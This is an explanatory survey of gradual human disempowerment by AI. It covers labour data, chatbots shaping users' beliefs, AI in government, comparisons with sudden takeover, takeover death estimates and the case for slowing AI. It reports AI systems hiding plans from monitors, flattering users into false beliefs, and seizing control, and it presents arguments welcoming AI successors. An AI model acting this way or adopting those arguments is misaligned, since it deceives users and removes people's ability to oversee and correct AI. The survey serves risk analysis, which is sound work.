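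This is a good objection to any story in which the public passively goes along, but it is weaker against scenarios that include resistance, such as GO-Science's "Transformation Economy", which has large protests. Resistance also has to succeed in enough places. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and a country that resisted might fall behind one that didn't. The critique also lists psychological reactions that could have opposing effects. People may resist when they feel that something threatens their freedom, but they may also grow attached to AI systems and defend them. The critique gives good reasons to expect a more turbulent future than the gradual scenarios describe, but it doesn't show that people would keep control in the end.

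Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers what amounts to a reply, although it came out in March, five months before the critique. Sahoo accepts that people will be angry about many things. The trouble is that they will be angry about the wrong ones, because systems that compete for attention favour vivid, short-term crises over slow structural change. The argument has three parts:

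- Governments move money and staff to whatever is causing outrage, even when they know that something else matters more.
- Constant emergencies wear out the institutions that plan ahead. Economists who forecast slow-moving risks leave, or spend their time on the latest crisis, and after some decades nobody remembers how to do the work.
- AI systems go on pursuing the values that people gave them at the start. By 2050 those values are out of date, but the institutions that could have challenged them have withered.

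Suppose a factory closes and 2,000 people lose their jobs to machines. People protest, and the government pays for retraining. Meanwhile, the finance ministry replaces the last team that could check its AI forecasts, and no one protests because no one has heard of the team. The public has won retraining, but its government can no longer check the forecasts, which matters more.

In Sahoo's computer simulation, human institutions decline past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, or in 25 to 35 years with standard remedies such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of any government, so they mainly show what follows if one accepts the argument.

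The history of disaster policy suggests that short-sightedness has limits. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch spent over forty years building flood barriers. Public alarm over a visible crisis led to the kind of patient prevention that Sahoo expects it to destroy. Sahoo's own proposals, including constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over major decisions, also assume that governments can plan ahead if they act in time. But a peaceful takeover might never cause a visible disaster. The more that fear of the future can prompt governments to act without one, the stronger Jedlička's argument is and the weaker Sahoo's.

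### How fast organisations change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits Epoch AI's results. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence.

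If they are right, machines may not do most of the world's work by 2030 even if there is a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade its patients. Anthropic expects much faster progress in AI itself but accepts part of this argument, since more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election date set by a constitution.

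Slower change would give voters and regulators time to respond, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutions to use that time to reform. It wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment by itself, since a society could still hand over control over thirty years. Existing organisations may also be a poor guide to how fast the whole economy will change. A bank with 50,000 employees might take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but a new bank could open with 50 employees and use AI for the rest of the work. If customers moved to the new bank, finance could change much faster than the old bank did. Regulators could slow this by restricting banking licences, but companies in many industries don't need a licence.

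## Are people already losing influence to AI?

If people lose influence gradually, the early signs could appear years before machines can do most work, and they would be easy to confuse with ordinary use of a new tool. For example, an accountant who fills in tax forms with AI saves time, but she loses influence only if she signs forms she can no longer check, or if she wants to stop using the AI and can't.

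Several changes would be evidence that people in general are losing influence:

- People earn a shrinking share of national income from their work.
- Officials and managers still approve decisions, but they would approve almost anything that the AI proposed.
- Courts, tax offices and other public bodies can't do their jobs when their AI systems are down.
- AI systems choose most of what people read and hear, and writers and companies start producing things to please those systems.
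- People who want to return to the old way of working find that the necessary staff and skills are gone.

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily mean losing influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, since losing that skill doesn't stop them from acting on their own values. But a country whose whole fleet relied on a rival's satellites would be in a weaker position, even if every captain was happy with the change. So people can lose influence as a group even when each of them has gained something.

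Some of these changes also have other causes. In the United States, workers' share of income fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, and economists still disagree about why. A further fall today wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

### First jobs

Some of the most detailed evidence about AI and jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

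Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. From November 2022 to June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The gap is largest in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

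This looks like an effect of AI, but differences in education may explain part of it. Before adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be chance. However, AI may be especially good at the book knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and that the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

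Hiring has followed a similar pattern in France. The Banque de France (the central bank) and the business school HEC Paris studied administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and 7.5% in the least exposed. But young people who already had permanent jobs were also staying in them, with departures down 23% and 6% respectively. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, the Banque de France's account of the research, that total employment at companies using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

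Statistics Canada, however, examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job losses, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace people. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the jobs it might replace. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when companies may have hired too many people.

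These results conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian age group includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, so its average could easily hide a change among new graduates. The French figures cover only permanent jobs. Canada also had American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi said it was hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else. None of the three studies found mass displacement. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a European Central Bank article, likewise found little effect on total American employment so far, but growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed occupations. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, thinks it is too early to determine the total effect, partly because companies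 still make only modest use of AI.

The loss of entry-level jobs doesn't reduce people's influence much right away. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and employers have changed how many people they employ rather than their base pay. The danger is further off, because most people who can tell when an AI system has made a legal or financial mistake learned how in a junior job. If law firms stopped training graduates this year, they would still have plenty of experienced lawyers in 2036, but by 2056 nearly all of those lawyers would be over fifty. A firm would then struggle to stop relying on AI. Four years of data can't show whether this will happen, since employers may create new kinds of junior job.

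### How much people use AI

A minority of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, though its use is more common in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. In Gallup's surveys, more American employees say they use AI at work occasionally than daily.

French companies appear to use AI much more. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026, two-thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Much of the difference may arise because the French survey left out companies with fewer than 20 employees. Only 31% of the French companies using generative AI had seen productivity gains. The surveyed companies expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

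None of these surveys measured influence. A company counts as a user whether its staff tidy up emails with AI or let it set prices and choose suppliers. The figures do limit how much influence people can have lost, since companies whose staff rarely use AI are unlikely to have handed it their main decisions. Some frontier AI companies are exceptions, including Anthropic, which estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. Averages could also miss an important change, because a few banks or ministries that relied heavily on AI would matter more than thousands of shops that didn't use it.

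### Letting AI act for you

Personal AI agents take over choices as well as tasks. OpenAI and other companies offer subscribers an agent that can browse the web, write emails and buy things for them.

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent for a reliable washing machine under $600. If she reads its shortlist and picks one, the agent has helped her roughly as much as a good shop assistant would. But if millions of people accept whatever their agents buy, manufacturers have less reason to please customers and more reason to make what the agents pick. People would still be spending the money, but they would have less say in what companies made. A better test of how often people defer to agents than counting users would be to ask people to choose for themselves before seeing the agent's choice, then record how often they switched to it and whether they were later glad they did. A count of users can't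 separate people who accept the agent's choice from people who make their own.

The evidence about conversations with chatbots is better. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers, Duvenaud and Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. To protect privacy, one Claude model screened the conversations and a stronger one rated them from "none" to "severe".

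Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with people who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, which people discuss far more often.

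The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, people had taken actions that seemed not to fit their values, such as sending a romantic message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. One common complaint was "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot.

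The true rates could also be lower. When severe cases are this rare, false alarms can make up a large share of what even a very accurate classifier flags. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that isn't precise enough to rule this out. The study also has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether AI does this more than friends, who also write each other's breakup messages and tell each other that an ex was toxic.

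Two findings are more worrying than the low rates suggest. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of users who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more positively than the average conversation. A company that trained its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, and customers might not leave. This fits the theory that competition can reduce people's influence while giving them what they want in the short term. Someone who lets Claude make their relationship decisions hasn't given it any power over society, but the consequences would be much larger if a finance minister took advice the same way.

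### AI in government decisions

Officials have already signed AI drafts without properly checking them. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both rulings had gone out without the usual review. The judges had clearly approved decisions without really making them. Lawyers noticed the errors, however, and the judges were able to withdraw the rulings and write new ones.

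Officials also used AI to help decide which public contracts to cancel. In early 2025 an engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. In June ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The tool had valued over a thousand of the flagged contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer said that nobody should act on the results without checking them, but outsiders cannot easily tell how carefully anyone checked, or whether officials would have cancelled the same contracts without the tool.

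Governments are now planning to give AI a regular role in their work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Albania's prime minister went further in September 2025 by naming an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement, though the title isn't evidence that Diella decides who wins contracts.

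People also trusted computers too much before modern AI. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, many on the evidence of faulty accounting software called Horizon. Overturning those convictions took years, even though the software was simple by today's standards and had no goals of its own. Officials who defer to AI may be repeating this mistake, and AI makes it easier to repeat across many kinds of decision because it can write a plausible argument for almost anything. These cases don't show how common deferring to AI is, since they became public only because something went wrong or someone wanted publicity. They also don't show that any of these institutions would be unable to work without AI.

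### Ordinary automation or the start of something else?

Ordinary automation explains most of this evidence. Employers have stopped filling some junior jobs, as they did when earlier machines arrived, and most people could still stop using AI without much trouble. The closest matches to gradual disempowerment are the unchecked rulings and the conversations in which people hand over personal decisions, but both are uncommon. There is no good evidence yet that AI has given people as a whole less say in how their societies are run.

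This is only mildly reassuring, because gradual disempowerment would probably start out looking like ordinary automation. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics. The most useful measurements would be ones on which the two explanations disagree:

| Measurement | Ordinary automation | Early disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Put deliberate errors in AI drafts | Officials catch most of them | Officials approve most of them |
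| Switch the AI off for a week | Work slows down | Essential work stops |
| Count people who can check AI's work | Numbers hold up as new junior jobs appear | Numbers fall as experts retire |
| Follow workers' share of income | It steadies as people find other work | It keeps falling, and governments rely less on taxing wages |
| Compare laws with what voters want | Voters still win some disputes with AI companies | Voters rarely win, even with large majorities |

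Testers can learn more about how carefully officials check an AI by inserting deliberate errors into its output than by counting how often officials overrule it. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a careful official should overrule it only once in 100 cases, and a careless one might never do so. With so few disagreements, it could take years to tell the two apart. If testers insert 50 errors and one official catches 45 while another catches 5, the difference is obvious. The errors would have to resemble the ones the AI really makes, and someone would have to remove them before they affected anyone.

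Culture is harder to measure. Sahoo proposes an index that is a weighted average of four scores: the share of popular culture that people make, the share of selection that people do, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse the results are. With equal weights and scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the index would be 0.65. If the score for human-made culture then fell to 0.6 while diversity rose to 0.8, the index wouldn't change, although many writers and musicians would have lost their audience. Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any one score falls too fast. The index also doesn't measure whether people mind these changes.

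Surveys could supply part of such an index by asking people how often they turn to AI for advice or company, and how many close friends they have. If those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, AI wouldn't necessarily be the cause, because lonely people may be more likely to seek it out. Surveying the same people each year would help to show whether AI was replacing their friends or adding to them.

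## Would it be a catastrophe, and how does it compare with others?

Suppose a peaceful takeover goes about as well as it could. Everyone is safe and healthy, lives in a good house and has as much to spend as a surgeon does today. Nobody died or went to prison along the way. AI systems own nearly everything else and make all the important decisions, and people can't change that.

By one common definition, even this comfortable world could be an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of humanity but people could eventually recover. They call it existential if it would wipe people out or permanently prevent civilisation from achieving its potential, including by permanently disempowering people. The definition doesn't settle whether the comfortable world is bad, because its AI systems might achieve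 great things and people disagree about whether those would count towards civilisation's potential.

### Why it could be a catastrophe even if people live well

Nobody in the comfortable world could correct its mistakes. In 1750 slavery was legal in much of the world, and many educated people saw nothing wrong with it. Later generations changed their minds and abolished it. If AI systems had taken permanent control in 1750 with the values of the time, later generations could have changed their minds without being able to abolish slavery. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, and a permanent handover might preserve them. Grey and Segerie call this value lock-in. The people who handed over control would also be deciding for everyone born afterwards. This argument applies mostly to AI systems whose goals stay fixed, since others might keep improving morally, perhaps faster than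 people do.

People's welfare would also depend on the goodwill or interests of the AI systems. If there were a 1% chance each decade that the systems stopped treating people well, good treatment would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Human governments turn bad much more often, but people have often managed to replace them, whereas in the comfortable world a single failure could be permanent.

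The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to this dependence even if the failure never came. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time without answering to anyone. Still, most people in history have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and a medieval peasant would probably have been glad to move to the comfortable world. But the peasant's lord needed someone to work the land, and the peasant's descendants eventually won the vote.

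Grey and Segerie also describe "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. People might feel they had no purpose if AI systems did everything meaningful better than they could. This risk seems a weaker reason to call the comfortable world a catastrophe. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still enjoy chess. People could also lose their sense of purpose while keeping full control of their governments, so the problem doesn't really depend on who holds power.

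### Those who would accept or welcome it

Barnett mainly objects to AI systems seizing power suddenly, by violence or by breaking the law, against society's wishes. If they gained it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade, Barnett would object far less. Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, gives several reasons:

- Advanced AI systems will probably be conscious, so their interests matter even if they don't want what people want.
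- They will learn from human writing, so they will largely share human social and moral concepts.
- They could speed up medical research and greatly improve the lives of people who are already alive.

Barnett therefore considers it largely arbitrary to prefer human values to AI values, and would be as happy to give some control of the future to AI systems as to human children. But Barnett wouldn't cure ageing if that raised the chance of human extinction by something like 40 percentage points.

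The comfortable world seems to meet Barnett's conditions, provided that the AI systems gained their power lawfully. But the comparison with children supports giving AI systems some control, and in the comfortable world they have nearly all of it. One could reply that their share should reflect their numbers. If there were a million conscious AI systems for every person, equal shares would leave people with about a millionth of the control. That share then depends heavily on how to count minds that can copy themselves, because any system could increase its fair share by copying itself. If AI systems are not conscious, the only remaining reason to give them control is the benefits to people, and people might get those without giving up control.

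In a discussion of Barnett's views, one participant objected that the changes AI brings would very likely be irreversible. Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that the same caution would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another participant answered that a good result doesn't show that caution would have been unreasonable beforehand. The industrial revolution also differs in that voters could later correct its harms, as they did by passing laws against employing small children in factories. Later voters in the comfortable world would have no such power.

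Some people would go further and welcome AI systems as humanity's heirs. *A gentle apocalypse*, an essay on an online forum, describes a world much like the comfortable one. AI companions satisfy people so well that other humans become tiresome, hardly anyone has children, and the species dies out happily. The essay suggests this may not be so bad, because AI that has spent decades learning what people want would carry on their values, as children do.

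Readers of the essay pointed out that an AI can understand human values in detail without caring about them, and that good behaviour under supervision doesn't show how a system will behave once supervision ends. One added that the same reasoning would excuse any genocide whose perpetrators had descendants. The essay's author also thinks it is meaningless to ask whether AI is conscious, and imagines the systems as statistical models with no interests. If nothing in the AI economy can enjoy anything, a galaxy full of its factories is worth no more than an empty one, and it is hard to see who would benefit from the inheritance.

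The case for AI successors is stronger if they are conscious and enjoy their lives. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, have no reason to care whether that wellbeing is human. As Barnett notes, they might prefer a huge population of AI minds to a small population of rich people. But nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious, so anyone who chose human extinction for this reason would be relying on a guess that the AIs were conscious.

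Losing control to AI seems seriously bad even if people live comfortably afterwards, though much less bad than the deaths of billions of people. It would be less bad still if people could take control back.

### Losing influence and losing it for good

People can have little influence today and still be able to recover it, or have plenty today and be about to lose it permanently. The October 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which traces how AI could cause disaster and what might prevent it, uses separate quantities for these:

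- H(t), between 0 and 1, is how much influence people have at time t.
- Q = P(no permanent loss | F) is the chance that people keep their influence or get it back, given some hazardous process F, such as the rapid automation of government.

In one imaginary country, AI runs nearly everything under a ten-year trial, but the law ends the trial automatically and the government pays thousands of trained staff to stand by. H might be only 0.2 there, and Q might be 0.95. In another country, people still make most decisions, but the universities have stopped training engineers and the army is replacing its last human officers. H might be 0.7 there, and Q only 0.4. Someone who measured only present influence would worry more about the first country, although the second is more worrying.

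The analysis offers no way to measure H and no estimates of Q, so it can't settle how worried people should be. But it does clarify that pessimists have to explain why people would never have a realistic way to reverse their dependence, because even fifty years of it wouldn't be enough to make the case.

The analysis separates disasters that begin with a catastrophe from those that don't. Let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, or disempowerment. Then

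P(E) = p(1 − Q′) + P(E without a catastrophe)

where p is the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, and Q′ is the chance of getting through it without any of the three outcomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 10% and Q′ is 80%. The first part is then 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total is 5%, and a forecaster who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

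### Decisive and accumulative risk

A disaster that builds up slowly isn't necessarily a peaceful takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or does permanent damage, as when a superintelligence turns on people. In accumulative risk, smaller harms gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

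Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI propaganda targets each person individually, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any of these problems alone, but they make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust any news might ignore a real warning about a cyberattack. A shock that a healthy society would absorb could then start a chain of failures.

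Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario together with that of Kulveit and colleagues, because both describe people losing influence gradually. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions weaken until they break, whereas in a peaceful takeover they might work better than ever without being accountable to people. A government that watched for riots, blackouts and bank failures might notice the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes but miss a peaceful takeover.

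*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks by, among other things, whether anyone intends the harm, whether one system or many cause it, and whether it follows a simple chain of events. A biological attack is intentional and fairly direct, while gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many systems, and includes feedback that makes it hard to trace.

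Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. After traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms, automated selling helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values. The fall and rebound took less than half an hour. The crash fits accumulative risk well, because it shows how gradual adoption can lead to a sudden failure. But it is a poor precedent for a peaceful takeover, since the market recovered almost at once and people stayed in charge.

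Chin's analysis is more useful for deciding where to put defences. Developers can make AI worse at designing pathogens, and governments can prepare for pandemics in case that fails. Chin puts most defences against sudden loss of control early, for example by halting development as AI approaches dangerous levels of skill at AI research. Early defences are harder to apply against gradual loss of control, because the danger comes from AI that is good at useful work, which people want. Most defences therefore have to come later, in how society uses AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

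### Five catastrophes compared

| Scenario | Speed | Warning signs | Who intends it | Deaths | Can people reverse it? | Defences that might work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful takeover | Years or decades | Many, but easy to mistake for progress | Perhaps nobody | Possibly none | Yes at first, perhaps never later | Keeping people able to run and overrule essential systems |
| Sudden takeover by AI | Days to months | Few, if the AI hides its plans | The AI | Anywhere from few to everyone | Probably not, once it succeeds | Alignment, monitoring, not building the system |
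| Small human group seizes power with AI | Days, after long preparation | Purges, secret control of AI systems | The group | Few to millions | Difficult, though rulers quarrel and die | Divided control of AI, systems that refuse illegal orders |
| Biological or cyber attack | Hours to months | Few before the attack | The attackers | Few to billions | Survivors can usually rebuild | Limits on dangerous help from AI, vaccines, backup systems |
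| War between AI powers | Minutes to years | Arms races and crises | Governments, or nobody if it starts by accident | Thousands to billions | Usually, unless it destroys too much | Treaties, hotlines, human control of weapons |

Deaths are the clearest difference between a peaceful takeover and a sudden one. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized power, about half of the people alive would die on average. The estimate combines a 25% chance of extinction with a 75% chance that humanity survives but about 35% of people die (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). The chance of extinction isn't higher, because keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even slight concern for people might be enough for the systems to do it.

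These numbers are rough guesses. The essay puts the chance that AI systems would have at least slight concern for people at perhaps 85%, but one reader who accepted the basic reasoning put it at no more than 10–15%. The estimate excludes power that AI systems gain by paying or trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the deal, so it doesn't apply to a lawful takeover.

For an ordinary citizen, rule by a small human group with AI might feel much like a peaceful AI takeover, because the citizen would have no influence in either case. Human rulers need clean air and food, so they have a reason to keep the planet habitable that AI systems may lack. But they may also hold grudges, and many such rulers have persecuted their opponents. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* considers this kind of power especially persistent, because the organisations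 that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it.

A defence against one of these catastrophes can make another more likely. Better alignment makes a sudden AI takeover less likely, but a perfectly obedient AI would also suit a dictator. Giving everyone access to powerful AI makes it harder for a small group to seize power, but easier for a terrorist to get help with a pathogen. Widespread access also intensifies competition, which could speed up a peaceful takeover. Keeping trained people in power stations and hospitals has fewer drawbacks of this kind. It would help after a cyberattack and make it harder for anyone to hold the country hostage, though it costs money every year and may look wasteful when nothing has gone wrong.

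### How one catastrophe could lead to another

Dependence on AI could make a later seizure of power much easier. Suppose a coup works only if 20 senior officers all obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The coup then works about 12% of the time. If machines that always obey have replaced 15 of the officers, it works about 59% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officers influence one another, but an AI that wanted to take over would benefit in the same way. In either case, people would have made the seizure easier years earlier, through peaceful, legal changes.

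War could also speed up a peaceful AI takeover. A country that feared defeat might let AI choose targets, run its factories and manage its budget, and might not take those powers back when the fighting stopped. A pandemic could have a similar effect by leaving too few healthy people to run essential services.

A disaster could make people more careful. If an AI system tried to seize a power grid and failed, voters might demand human control of every important system, which would make a peaceful takeover less likely.

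### How likely are they?

None of the well-known surveys gives a probability for a peaceful takeover. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected a peaceful loss of control with no deaths could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The question also set no deadline.

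Surveys that count deaths exclude a peaceful takeover unless it later turns deadly. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results of a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about AI-related catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years.

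*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower threshold. Harms count as catastrophic if, for example, they kill more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or do civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. A single cyberattack could conceivably cost $100 billion, so the paper's high percentages aren't forecasts of anything close to extinction. A peaceful takeover could count as damage to democratic norms, but the headline results don't give it a separate probability.

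| When | Who answered | Question | Answer (median unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Experts on various risks | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 1% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
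| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an outcome closer to a human group seizing power. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen through ordinary politics, with AI playing only a small part.

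People also disagree about what "permanent disempowerment" includes. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them didn't count futures in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Another expected a significant chance of disempowerment but thought the future might still be good.

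The nearest thing to an estimate for the peaceful case comes from an August 2020 survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers. They estimated how likely different scenarios were, assuming an existential catastrophe from AI had happened. In one scenario, as in the first part of Christiano's 2019 story, AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence over the future. The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. If the overall chance of an AI catastrophe were 5%, the chance of this one would therefore be roughly 0.5%. The researchers typically rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

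Individual forecasts can be far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote one researcher who gives a 40% chance that humanity fatally loses control between 2030 and 2040, most likely through the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The last humans would then die between 2040 and 2050. This scenario begins like a peaceful takeover, but the researcher gives no separate probability that people lose power and continue to live well.

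## Why slow AI research on purpose?

People who want to slow AI research mostly want more time, because they think AI systems are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them. Some want a pause, which would temporarily stop all training of more capable models. Others prefer pacing, which would let capabilities keep growing but more slowly. Either would also delay whatever good AI can do, including curing diseases. The case for slowing therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time and how many would die because those benefits came later.

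### How the case developed

For years, even people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom discussed slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that AI safety researchers had dismissed the idea without analysing it. She said they were willing to try designing a godlike, perfectly good machine, but thought it hopelessly ambitious to ask people not to build a dangerous one. Grace argued that slowing AI deserved proper thought and guessed that it was probably wise, but didn't claim to have shown this.

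Some people dismissed the idea of slowing AI research because they believed that people always build valuable technology. Grace listed counterexamples. Scientists in very different countries have mostly avoided human cloning, although no binding worldwide treaty bans it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine ban shows that restraint is possible but not that it is good, since the ban may have caused many deaths. Few of these technologies offered companies and armies as much as AI does.

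Another reason was that AI looked like an arms race, in which whoever holds back loses. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player 10 instead. A player's average result is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
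|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

In an ordinary arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. In this game, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. This conclusion depends on the numbers. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, but that figure comes from treating a disaster that kills everyone as no worse than losing the race. If the disaster were ten times as bad as losing, the threshold would fall to about 8%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%, which is slightly below that threshold, so building would still always be better.

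In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter asked whether people should automate all jobs and develop minds that might replace humans, and argued that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

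The institute's October 2025 statement was narrower. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Six months is barely enough time to draft a law, but this ban could last for decades, or forever if scientists never agreed.

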